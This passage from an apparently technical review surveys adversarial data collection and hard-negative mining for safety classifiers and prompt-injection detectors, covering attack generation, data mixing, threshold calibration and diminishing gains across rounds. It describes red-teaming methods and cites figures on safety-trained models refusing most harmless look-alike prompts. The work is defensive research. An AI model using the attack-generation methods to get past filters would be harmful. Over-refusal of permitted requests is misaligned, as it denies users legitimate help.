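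Workers in that experiment only looked for offensive messages that the filter accepted, and the harmless examples came from an existing set of friendly conversations. Vidgen's annotators looked for both offensive texts that the classifier accepted and harmless texts that it flagged. From the second round on, they also edited texts slightly to reverse the correct label, for example by negating an attack or aiming it at the local council instead of an ethnic group.

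These harmless counterparts seem to have affected the classifier's results on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases. Its overall accuracy started at 60%. After one round in which 65% of the new texts were hateful, it classified 91% of hateful cases correctly but only 67% of harmless ones, a lower share of harmless cases than before that round. By the end, after rounds that were evenly split between hateful and harmless texts and included many altered pairs, it classified 95% of hateful cases and 93% of harmless ones correctly.

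Vidgen and colleagues did not collect a matching set of ordinary texts, so more data of any kind might have produced some of this gain. They had also given annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests many of the same ones. Training on one round of attacks did not improve scores on texts from their own later rounds. The classifier trained on that round had a macro F1 (the average of F1 for the two classes) of 62.9% on round three, compared with 66.1% for the original, and the two were equal on round four. After a second round of data, the scores rose to 77.0% on round three and 74.8% on round four.

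When Nie and colleagues replaced part of their ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data, accuracy on their three adversarial test sets rose by 15 to 28 points. Accuracy on two ordinary datasets changed by half a point or less.

Those adversarial gains are less impressive than they look, because a version of the final model that never received the premise got 46.3% of round two's test right, compared with 48.9% for the full model. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the model must have learned patterns in how people write hypotheses meant to fool a model. A filter for malicious prompts could likewise learn its attackers' writing habits, which would help only while they kept writing that way.

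Ziegler and colleagues found no change on ordinary text, but the original classifier missed so little that there was little room for improvement. In a test with 2,447 injurious texts, the original and final classifiers each missed two. Random testing therefore showed no difference between them, although the final classifier took twice as long to attack. The test used a threshold of about 0.002, much stricter than the 0.05 that contractors had to get below when they collected attacks, so its miss rate is weak evidence of how easy those attacks were to find.

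### Does an example have to fool the classifier?

These studies don't separate two possible benefits. People write differently when they are trying to fool a model, and developers may then keep only the texts that succeed. Mining depends on the second step. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) separated the two in a large randomised experiment.

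The researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups, which wrote questions about the same short Wikipedia passages. Two groups each had a different model to fool, and workers earned a bonus for each question that fooled it. The third group wrote questions with no model present. The researchers then built training sets with the same number of questions per passage. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, one was a random sample of all questions written to fool it, and one contained questions written with no model present.

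The table shows the results after they added each set to 23,100 existing questions and trained RoBERTa on the combined data. The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over the datasets in each group.

| Questions added | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| 11,300 ordinary questions | 28.7% | 47.7% |
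| 11,300 written to fool BERT, chosen at random | 37.0% | 47.0% |
| 11,300 that did fool BERT | 36.9% | 42.2% |

Training on questions written to fool the model raised scores on the adversarial tests by about 8 points. Keeping only the questions that succeeded gave no further gain on those tests and lowered scores on the twelve other datasets by nearly 5 points. The random sample did better on all twelve. With BERT in place of RoBERTa, adding the successful questions raised the average on the other datasets, but by less than adding either of the alternatives.

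This is the best evidence from these experiments against training only on errors. Label errors are one likely cause, since checkers looked at only about a fifth of the questions. Selection also made the questions less representative. In the validation sets, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT, probably because BERT was good at answering questions about dates.

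The result comes from question answering, and a binary filter may behave differently. Anyone running a pipeline like HASTE could easily test this by keeping a random sample of the generated attacks, including those the detector caught, and comparing it with an equal number of missed ones.

### Twenty rounds with a frozen or updated model

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round. Wallace and colleagues suspected that adversarial data needs many rounds to be useful, because people turn to new kinds of attack with each new model. They limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books so that they could run twenty rounds. Workers wrote hypotheses and labelled whether each one followed from its paragraph.

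They ran three versions in parallel, with different workers:

- With no model, workers simply wrote hypotheses.
- With a frozen model, workers tried to fool the same RoBERTa model in every round.
- With an updated model, they tried to fool a model that had trained on all the data from earlier rounds.

Each version collected 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total. Three other workers labelled every hypothesis without seeing the original label. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and the hypothesis stayed only if four of the five agreed. The final training sets had about 7,000 examples each, or roughly 700 per paragraph.

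The main test set was harder than crowd-written data but not adversarial. NLI researchers, including three of the experimenters, wrote its 1,000 hypotheses about the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model, and 21 of these later failed a check by crowd workers.

For the first four rounds, the data collected with no model gave the best accuracy. Its gains then levelled off, while the adversarial data kept helping. After twenty rounds, the model trained on updated-model data reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on data collected with no model, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on frozen-model data scored in between, and the differences between the three models were all statistically significant.

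The frozen and updated versions differed in how people attacked. Workers fooled the frozen model about as often in round twenty as in round one, so they had no reason to stop using a trick that worked. Against the updated model their success rate fell, and the grammar of their hypotheses became steadily more complex. The final datasets show the same contrast:

| | No model | Frozen model | Updated model |
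|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that passed the label check | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Distinct words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that never sees the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of high-overlap hypotheses that follow | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

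All rows except the first use samples of equal size. The last two measure artifacts, which are patterns that let a model predict the label without understanding the paragraph. In ordinary NLI data, for example, a hypothesis that repeats most of the paragraph's words often follows from it, so a model can do well by counting shared words. Both adversarial datasets had fewer artifacts, presumably because a model that relies on such a pattern is easy to fool with examples that break the pattern.

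The evidence on diversity is weaker. Hypotheses in the updated-model data were 20% longer than those in the ordinary data, but the number of distinct two-word sequences was only 10% higher. Longer texts contain more distinct words even when they are no more varied, so length alone could explain the increase. The similarity score is more informative. The frozen-model examples were slightly more alike than the ordinary ones, and only the updated-model examples were less alike.

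Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, because people took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value in the long run, since ordinary data had stopped helping much. For a small budget, their results favour ordinary data even more than the four-round lead suggests, because the money for four ordinary rounds buys only two adversarial ones.

The gains carried over to another model. ALBERT, which was not used to collect the data, reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with frozen-model data and 85.8% with updated-model data. The lead over ordinary data was about half what it had been with RoBERTa. The test had 979 examples, so the 1.2-point difference between frozen-model and updated-model data could be due to chance.

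After twenty rounds, the model had learned a great deal about the ten paragraphs, but the gains did not carry over to other texts. All three final models did about as well as the model they had started from on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shared words, and on a section of MNLI with unfamiliar genres. The equivalent for a filter would be learning to detect new attacks only of familiar types.

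### From people to language models

Mining led only early on in HASTE, whereas adversarial data pulled ahead late in Wallace's experiment. The tests may explain part of the difference, because HASTE's may have been too easy, while Wallace's models were still well below human accuracy. Wallace's experiment also updated its model nineteen times, while most of HASTE's passes mined a frozen detector. A developer who wants Wallace's long-run benefit should probably retrain more often than HASTE did. LLM2LLM's gains from repeated retraining suggest that this also applies to machine-written texts.

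It is less clear whether a language model can replace human attackers. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train one to attack their injury classifier. Language models are much better now, but a recent comparison suggests they can overlook some attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues asked people and Llama 3.3 to rewrite personal stories so that a frozen lie detector would misjudge them. Both had up to ten tries and saw the detector's confidence after each.

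| Task | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama 3.3 did very well at one task and very poorly at the other. Pfründer and colleagues found signs that it made generic changes that the detector associated with truth, whatever the task, while people made more targeted use of cues to deception. If a generator used for hard-negative mining has a similar bias, its overall success rate can be high even though it barely explores one kind of error. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and a stronger model might not have this weakness. The researchers didn't retrain the detector, so the experiment doesn't show whether attacks by people or by the model make better training data.

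*VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to repeating the NLI experiments without people. Llama 4 Scout wrote hypotheses for a RoBERTa model, and the pipeline kept only those that RoBERTa misclassified and that three other language models all labelled as intended. Retraining on these raised accuracy on the SNLI dataset from 88.5% to 92.6%, while adding paraphrases instead lowered it to 84.7%. The label check by the three models added between 0.9 and 2.0 points across three datasets, which supports checking labels even when a model writes all the examples.

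The gain that Kazoom and colleagues report on Adversarial NLI, from 75.0% to 81.0%, is hard to accept as it stands. Nie and colleagues got only 31.1% on that dataset with a larger RoBERTa model and more non-adversarial training data, and 53.7% after training on the adversarial data. Kazoom and colleagues must have used a different or easier version of the test. They also did not compare their texts with human-written attacks, so VAULT is evidence that automated mining can help an NLI model, but it does not show that mined texts work as well as human-written ones.

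Language models may be ready to replace people at checking adversarial examples sooner than at writing them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers for TikTok on labels from people or language models. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did considerably better than those trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. Nobody wrote those texts to deceive a classifier, so the result may not hold for adversarial examples.

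HASTE relies partly on human adversaries. Chen and colleagues drew some of their seed attacks from jailbreaks that people had used in practice and from public hacking challenges, so people had already invented some of the attacks before GPT-4o wrote its first prompt. Experiments with human adversaries could check how much GPT-4o contributes by giving people a few hours with the retrained detector and seeing whether they get through with attacks that ten rounds of mining never produced.

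## How much mined data should be mixed with the seed data?

No single proportion suits every classifier. The best proportion in published experiments ranges from 1% to 100% adversarial data, partly because researchers define "adversarial" and measure the proportion differently. Too much mined data mainly makes the classifier worse at classifying harmless texts.

### What the mix trades off

Training on mined texts corrects known errors, but training on them alone can cause catastrophic forgetting, where a classifier gets worse at cases it used to handle well. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), on a language model, describes a remedy called replay, which mixes data from the original training into the new data. For a text classifier, that means training on seed data along with the mined texts.

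The gradient explains why replay works. An ordinary attack that scores 0.98 barely affects training, but if training on mined texts lowers its score to 0.60, its gradient becomes twenty times as large and pushes the score back up, provided the attack is still in the training data. A little seed data can therefore prevent a lot of forgetting, but perhaps not all of it. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) mixed 2 old examples into each batch of 32 during further training of a language model. In a stress test, this at least halved the loss of accuracy but left it just above 3 points, the limit set in advance for counting the problem as prevented.

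*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that replaying too many safety examples makes a language model refuse harmless requests more often. The seed data in the mix should therefore include ordinary harmless texts as well as ordinary attacks.

Retraining from the original state avoids forgetting in the strict sense, but the proportion of mined data still matters because it changes how common each type of attack is in training. Suppose 5% of real attacks use a cipher, the seed data contain no cipher attacks, and mining finds only cipher attacks. If mined texts make up 5% of the harmful class, cipher attacks are as common in that class as they are among real attacks. At 30%, they are six times as common, and the classifier may become too quick to treat any encoded text as harmful. Going above 5% can still make sense, because a difficult type of attack may take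 more examples to learn and attackers will favor whatever gets through. The right proportion depends on what the seed data lack, which differs between classifiers.

### Adding and replacing

"30% mined data" can describe at least three different training sets. With 10,000 seed texts, they are:

| Method | Seed texts | Mined texts | Mined share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 30% of the seed data | 7,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
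| Add mined texts equal to 30% of the seed data | 10,000 | 3,000 | 23% |
| Add mined texts until they make up 30% | 10,000 | 4,286 | 30% |

Adding mined examples to the seed data keeps all the seed data, but any improvement could come from having more data. Replacing seed examples with mined ones holds the total fixed, which makes the comparison fairer, but it discards ordinary examples that the classifier may need. In the experiments with human adversaries, Nie and colleagues replaced data and Dinan and colleagues added it.

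A developer can also keep everything and change the weights. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, minimise

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{orig}}$$

where the two losses are for the adversarial and original data, and α is the weight on the adversarial data. With this method, the mix no longer depends on how many texts of each kind the developer has.

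### What experiments have found

#### The 10–30% rule

In *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) recommend 10–30% adversarial examples as a rule of thumb. They call a text "human-adversarial" if it is nearly identical to another training text but has a different label, such as a restaurant review in which the lasagne is "under cooked" instead of "awesome". They replaced ordinary negative examples with adversarial ones, so the size of the training set and its class balance stayed the same. They trained each model five times.

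The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on 500 film reviews. The altered reviews in the last column are film reviews with small edits that change the correct label.

| Adversarial rate | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | Tweets | Altered film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.0% | 85.3% | 70.2% | 79.9% |
| 10% | 86.2% | 87.5% | 77.0% | 86.3% |
| 20% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 72.4% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% |
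| 90% | 85.1% | 85.5% | 67.9% | 91.3% |

A rate of 10% was best on the three tests of ordinary text, and 90% was best on texts that resembled the adversarial examples. A developer who tests only on mined attacks would therefore probably choose too high a share. The film review results include no rates between 30% and 90%, so they do not show where performance starts to fall.

The gains were larger on two harder tasks. F1 rose from 47.6% to 62.9% at a rate of 10% for detecting combinations of keywords, and from 39.4% to 55.3% at a rate of 30% for finding relations between chemicals and proteins. RoBERTa was less consistent, and on tweets it did best with no adversarial examples. After training on 2,000 reviews, its accuracy on tweets was 76.6% without them and 68.7% at a rate of 10%.

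Elangovan and colleagues define the rate as the number of adversarial negatives divided by the number of *positive* examples, not the size of the training set. With 250 positive and 250 negative reviews, a rate of 10% means 25 adversarial texts, or about 5% of the training set. The best rates on the keyword and chemistry tasks are equivalent to about 2.5% and 8% of the training set. Making 30% of a training set adversarial therefore goes well beyond the rule.

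Elangovan and colleagues ran another experiment, on the keyword task, in which they added data instead of replacing it. While the classifier was weak, adding data that was 10% adversarial produced an F1 up to 20 points higher than adding only ordinary data. Once F1 reached about 80%, both helped equally. A filter that already catches most attacks may therefore gain less from including adversarial data than these figures suggest.

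They also tested near-copies with the *same* label, which language models often produce when asked for variations on a missed attack. Enlarging the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 texts with such copies made almost no difference. When copies replaced other positive examples, recall started to fall at a rate of about 30%. Limiting how many mined texts come from each cluster therefore becomes more important as the mined share grows.

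#### Word substitutions and trigger phrases

In *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) added adversarial texts to the training data in proportions from 0% to 40%. A program had replaced some words in these texts to fool a classifier without changing the meaning. Test accuracy rose until the proportion reached roughly 30%, then fell. The attack that had produced the texts also became less successful, by more than 10% against BERT and 5% against a simpler network. The paper's text describes news articles but a figure caption refers to a test of film reviews, so it is unclear which data they used. They concluded that developers have to find the right amount by experiment.

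In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) got their best results from adversarial data alone. They searched for short phrases that make a classifier misjudge almost any film review when added to the start of the review, then trained the classifier on reviews with these phrases attached. They repeated this for 100 rounds.

| Training data | Ordinary reviews | Reviews with a trigger phrase |
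|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews, plus all of them with triggers | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Reviews with triggers only | 83.9% | 48.8% |

This is weak evidence for dropping the seed data, because the adversarial set consisted of the seed reviews with a few words added in front, so the classifier still trained on every ordinary sentence. The test also contained only negative reviews, so a classifier that predicted "negative" more often would have improved on both measures. The accuracies are consistent with a test of 428 reviews, so the gain on ordinary text would be six reviews.

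#### A detector of malicious instructions

The experiment by Liu and colleagues is closest to the filters discussed here. Their detector removes malicious sentences from documents before an AI agent reads them. For example, it might remove an instruction on a web page to send money to an attacker. They further trained an existing detector on the original data and on attacks paraphrased by a language model, using different values of α. They then tested it against an attacker that rewrote each attack over six attempts, using feedback from the defended agent. For two benchmarks, the table shows the share of user tasks the agent completed without an attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

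| Weight on paraphrased attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.5% | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

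At a weight of 10%, the low end of the usual rule, the agent completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. A weight of 1% halved successful attacks on AgentDojo but lowered task completion by 7 points. The best weight also depended on the setting. Adversarial training made attacks much less successful in banking tasks while barely reducing task completion, but in GitHub tasks it reduced completion a lot and did little to stop attacks.

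The paraphrases may cause fewer lost tasks than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 for every mix, so some of the lost tasks may come from a general rise in scores, which a new threshold could fix. The 0% detector also had no further training, while all the others had three more passes through the data. On AgentDyn, completed tasks fell by 9 points at a weight of only 0.1%, and the extra training or chance is a more likely cause than the paraphrases.

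#### Four meanings of "adversarial"

| Study | Adversarial text | New label? | Selected for fooling a classifier? | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elangovan and colleagues | A small edit that changes the meaning | Yes | No | Replaces ordinary texts |
| Ni and colleagues | A text with some words replaced | No | Yes | Added |
| Arockiaraj and colleagues | A review with a short phrase in front | No | The phrase was | Added, or used alone |
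| Liu and colleagues | A paraphrased attack | No | No | Weighted in the loss |

A mined attack keeps its "malicious" label, and the developer selects it because the classifier missed it. Ni and colleagues' texts are the most similar in this respect, although each differs from an ordinary text by only a few words. The examples in the 10–30% rule instead show the classifier which detail changes the label, as pairing an attack with its harmless look-alike would. The rule is therefore better evidence for including such pairs than for any particular share of missed attacks.

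### Mixing in harmless look-alikes

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* examines the effect of training on hard attacks with nothing to balance them. The researchers trained some copies of the chat models on equal numbers of attacks and harmless look-alikes, and others on the attacks alone. In both cases, they used either a random half of the attacks or the hardest half, meaning those that most often drew a harmful response. The 8B and 3B models are versions of Llama 3 with about 8 and 3 billion parameters.

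| Training data | Successful attacks, 8B | Refused look-alikes, 8B | Refused ordinary prompts, 8B | Successful attacks, 3B | Refused look-alikes, 3B | Refused ordinary prompts, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
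| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training on attacks alone cut successful attacks to between 1% and 3%, but the models then refused between 74% and 94% of harmless look-alikes across two test sets. The 1:1 mix lowered those refusals to between 30% and 72%, still well above the starting rate. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals of look-alikes by at most 10 points, so the attacks caused the increase.

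Choosing the hardest attacks made little difference without the look-alikes, probably because successful attacks were already close to zero. With look-alikes in the mix, it led to fewer successful attacks but more refused look-alikes. The researchers suggest that the random half, which included easier attacks, taught the models to make finer distinctions. They trained each model only once and tried only one ratio, so they cannot say whether 1:1 is the best.

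The mixed models let more attacks through than the models trained on the hardest attacks alone, so their trade-offs are not strictly better, as the paper describes them. Which model is better depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the larger model receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. At the rates in the table, the version trained on the hardest attacks alone would let 2 attacks through and refuse about 32,000 harmless prompts. The mixed version would let 5 through and refuse about 14,300, and the original would let 11 or 12 through and refuse about 4,500. With attacks this rare, many operators would prefer the original.

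Kale and Vishwanath found similar evidence for a detector, which they trained with and without matched harmless texts and tested in applications it had not trained on. With the harmless texts, it wrongly flagged 10% of look-alikes instead of 81%, but caught only 58% of attacks in plain text instead of 89%. Some of that loss may be due to the threshold. On a different measure, with a threshold set on the training applications, the share of successful attacks that it flagged rose from 69% to 82%.

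### Correcting for class balance

Adding mined attacks also makes harmful texts more common in training, where they were probably far too common already. Developers often train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, though perhaps only 0.1% of real traffic is harmful. A score from such a classifier greatly overstates the probability of harm. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a text x is harmful are

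$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid \text{harmful})}{P(x\mid \text{harmless})} + \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

The last term depends only on how common harmful texts are. It is 0 when they make up half of the data and log(0.001/0.999), or about −6.9, when they make up 0.1%. A classifier's logit estimates the left-hand side for its training data, so if half of that data is harmful but only 0.1% of real traffic is, the developer subtracts 6.9 from the logit to adapt it to real traffic. For example, a raw score of 0.99 corresponds to a logit of 4.6, which becomes −2.3 after the subtraction, or a probability of 0.09. A text needs a raw score above 0.999 to be more likely harmful than harmless.

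This correction is valid only if the training texts in each class are a random sample of that class in real traffic, and mining deliberately breaks this condition. Suppose disguised attacks make up 2% of real attacks but 20% of those in the training data after mining, so that direct attacks fall from 98% to 80%. Disguised attacks are then ten times too common within their class, which adds log 10, or 2.3, to their logits. The correction should subtract 9.2 for texts that resemble disguised attacks and 6.7 for texts that resemble direct ones. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a 1% chance of harm for the first kind of text and an 11% chance for the second. Subtracting 6.9 from both leaves the first kind's scores too high and the second kind's slightly too low. Because mining shifts the two kinds' logits by different amounts, it also changes how the classifier ranks them against each other.

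Statisticians have worked out exact corrections for some forms of selective sampling. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, keep every example of the rare class and keep each example x of the common class with probability π(x). The correction is to subtract −log π(x) from the logit. If π(x) is 1/999 for every harmless text, the classes end up equal in size and the correction is the familiar 6.9. The correction varies from text to text if π(x) does.

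Fithian and Hastie's *Local case-control sampling* (2013) comes even closer to mining. Ordinary case-control sampling selects examples by label alone (*Surprise sampling*, 2020), while the local version also uses a preliminary model's prediction. It keeps each example with probability |y − p|, which is the size of both the model's error and the gradient. The log-odds in the resulting sample equal the true log-odds minus the preliminary model's logit, so adding that logit back removes the distortion.

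Most mining can't be corrected this way. If a developer takes only errors past a cutoff, every other text in the pool has a selection probability of zero, and no correction can recover information about those texts. For attacks written by a language model, the probability of appearing in real traffic is unknown.

The practical solution is to leave the scores alone and set the threshold on a random sample of unmined traffic. Suppose the developer can tolerate flagging 0.5% of traffic. In a sample of 20,000 texts, the threshold is the score that only 100 reach, and someone can read those 100 to see how many are harmful. The sample will contain only about 20 harmful texts, too few to measure the miss rate, so the developer has to measure it on a separate set of held-out attacks.

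Setting the threshold on mined data can make a classifier block far too many harmless texts in real traffic. On a balanced validation set of 2,000 texts, a lower threshold that catches 10 more attacks and wrongly flags 5 more harmless texts looks like an improvement. In a million texts of real traffic, of which 1,000 are harmful, the same change would catch 10 more attacks and block about 5,000 more harmless texts.

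### How to choose a mix

A developer can compare mixes with a fairly small experiment:

1. **Fix the total.** Use the same number of texts, half of them harmful, in every training set. Try mined shares of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the harmful half, replacing seed attacks at random. The low shares are worth including because the detector in Liu's experiment had already lost so much at 5%.
2. **Keep the harmless half the same.** Include harmless look-alikes in every training set, so that a difference between mixes cannot come from the harmless texts. If there is enough time, vary the share of look-alikes in a second experiment.
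3. **Give every mix the same training.** Start from the same model and take the same number of steps, including for the 0% mix.
4. **Repeat with at least five random seeds.** Six mixes with five seeds take 30 training runs, which is affordable for a small classifier.
5. **Set a separate threshold for every trained model.** Use the same sample of unmined traffic and the same limit on flagged texts each time.
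6. **Report both types of error on several tests.** Measure missed attacks on ordinary held-out attacks and on mined attacks kept out of training. Measure wrongly flagged texts on ordinary traffic and on look-alikes. Keep all paraphrases of a text on the same side of the split between training and test.

Shire and Kim show why repeated runs and separate thresholds matter. They trained the same DeBERTa detector with five random seeds, and the thresholds that maximised F1 on a validation set ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, F1 on an ordinary test hardly varied between seeds, but the share of harmless security-related prompts it wrongly flagged had a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that much variation and five seeds per mix, a difference of less than about 8 points in this share between two mixes could be chance.

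If several mixes do about equally well, the one with the least mined data is the safest choice, because it stays closest to the seed data and contains fewer of the label errors that mining tends to collect. The developer can then add back the seed texts left out of the experiment, using weights to keep the chosen proportion. Before running the held-out test, the developer can check that the larger training set does at least as well.

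## Why do later rounds of mining bring smaller gains?

Progress can level off whether or not the developer retrains the classifier between rounds. If the classifier is frozen, the share of new attacks that get past it soon stops rising because almost nothing in the search changes from round to round. If the developer retrains it after each round, accuracy stops rising, usually because few errors remain or because the search no longer finds useful ones. Retraining can end the plateau with a frozen classifier, but it may do little for one that has already been retrained over several rounds.

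### With a frozen classifier

In HASTE, nearly all of the frozen detector's loss of accuracy came in the first round. Chen and colleagues suggest that later attacks increasingly resembled earlier ones, but they infer this from the flat accuracy, which has a simpler explanation. In the settings without mining, GPT-4o gets five examples from the same seed attacks in every round. Neither the generator nor the detector changes, so the expected miss rate stays the same even if no two attacks are alike. With mining, the examples change once, from seed attacks to missed attacks, and the miss rate jumps. Every later round also uses missed attacks as examples, so there is little reason to expect a second jump.

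Redundancy matters more for the value of the attacks as training data. Suppose the attacks that a frozen classifier misses belong to K equally common families, such as attacks in one cipher or attacks built on one kind of role play. The expected number of families among n misses is

$$K\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^{n}\right]$$

With 100 attack families, the first 100 misses cover about 63 of them. The next three batches of 100 add about 23, 9 and 3. The miss rate stays constant, so a developer who tracks only that rate would keep collecting attacks that the classifier learns almost nothing new from.

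In practice the number of families is unknown and some are much rarer than others. The Good–Turing estimate can still approximate the chance that the next miss belongs to a new family. It divides the number of families seen exactly once by the number of misses so far. If 500 misses include 15 families with a single member, the next miss has about a 3% chance of coming from a new family. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides the attacks into families, so the clustering method has to stay the same between rounds.

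A recent defence for chat models shows a similar plateau. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a guard model to write instructions that steer a chat model away from a harmful answer. If a separate model judges the answer unsafe, the guard tries again with a record of its failures. No model is trained between attempts. Across four chat models and five kinds of attack, the average attack success rate was 47.3% with no defence, 4.1% with one guard attempt, 2.1% with up to two, and 2.0% with up to five or ten. Some of the remaining 2% may be requests that an initial filter wrongly labels safe and sends straight to the chat model, so more attempts by the guard would not stop them.

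### With a retrained classifier

#### Fewer errors remain

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of attacks. Half of those misses belong to one family, a quarter to another and an eighth to a third. The largest family supplies the most mined texts, so retraining tends to fix it first. If each round fixes one family, the miss rate falls by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25. The gains shrink even though each round removes the same share of the remaining errors, which is half.

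Chat model training provides similar evidence. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to rewrite harmful requests so that a chat model would answer them, then trained the chat model to refuse the rewrites. They ran this cycle three times and tested the chat model on five other kinds of attack. They gave its answers a harm score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the answers are more specific and convincing.

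| Cycle | Mean harm score | Reduction | Share of the remaining score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.479 | | |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.207 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.110 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.047 | 29% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns. The second cycle achieved about half as much as the first in absolute terms, but removed nearly the same share of what was left. Only the third cycle was clearly less effective.

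Gains also differ between attacks, which the average doesn't show. The second cycle reduced the harm score by 0.16, as much as the first, against an attack that revises its prompt after every refusal. But the first cycle alone brought 69% of the total reduction against an attack that evolves its prompts by random mutation. A developer who stopped when the average levelled off might stop too early for the hardest attacks.

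The training made the chat model refuse too often. After one cycle, it complied with only 44% of 250 safe prompts from a test of excessive refusal, although it refused none of 100 ordinary prompts.

#### Each search finds less

A search through 100,000 harmful candidates finds 10,000 misses if the classifier misses 10% of them, but only 500 if it misses 0.5%. Finding each miss then takes 20 times as many candidates. A developer with a fixed budget therefore trains on fewer errors in each round, and the gains shrink even if every error is as useful as before. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, people's success rate fell against the updated model but not against the frozen one, which is consistent with this explanation.

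Better attack strategies can raise the yield, but the supply of new strategies may run low. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard that checks an AI agent's actions against a written policy, such as a $500 limit on transfers. In each of ten rounds, a language model wrote requests using an archive of attack strategies, and the guard trained on the resulting actions. New strategies entered the archive only after a trial on training scenarios. The archive grew from 18 strategies to 25, with all seven additions in rounds 4 to 8. The lack of additions in rounds 9 and 10 is weak evidence that the supply had run out, since the first three rounds had also added none.

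The benefit of the new strategies is uncertain too. After ten rounds, forbidden actions got through in 8.2% of attacks on the guard trained with them, compared with 10.8% for a guard trained with the original archive. But of the 15 attacks that only the guard trained with the new strategies blocked, the other guard had flagged 13 for checking. When Shang and colleagues counted every flagged action as blocked, the advantage disappeared.

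A search's success rate can rise without the search becoming more productive. The attacker in CHASE succeeded 51% of the time in the first cycle, 62% in the second and 76% in the third, but the mean harm score of its attacks fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22 because the answers became vaguer and less convincing. Similarly, borderline texts can make up a growing share of a text filter's misses, as with the milder attacks that people found against Ziegler's final injury classifier, so counting only clear violations gives a better measure of yield.

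#### Label errors fill the mined set

As the classifier improves, label errors make up a growing share of its apparent misses. Later rounds can then teach it to block harmless texts that were mislabeled as harmful. Adding more candidates does not help, because it adds label errors in the same proportion.

#### Old errors return

The gain from a round is the number of errors it fixes minus the number it creates. If retraining fixes 40 misses and creates 35, the total number of errors falls by only 5. The classifier is still learning from the mined texts, but it is forgetting almost as quickly. The remedy is to include more seed data when retraining.

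Additional training examples can correct some errors and introduce others, which error totals alone don't show. On one of their tests, Shang and colleagues compared a guard trained with the growing archive to one trained with the original archive. Each wrongly blocked 9 of 152 harmless tasks, but only 7 of those tasks were the same. On a larger test, the guard trained with the growing archive caught 15 attacks that the other missed, and missed 1 that the other caught. However, it wrongly blocked 5 tasks that the other allowed, and allowed only 1 that the other wrongly blocked.

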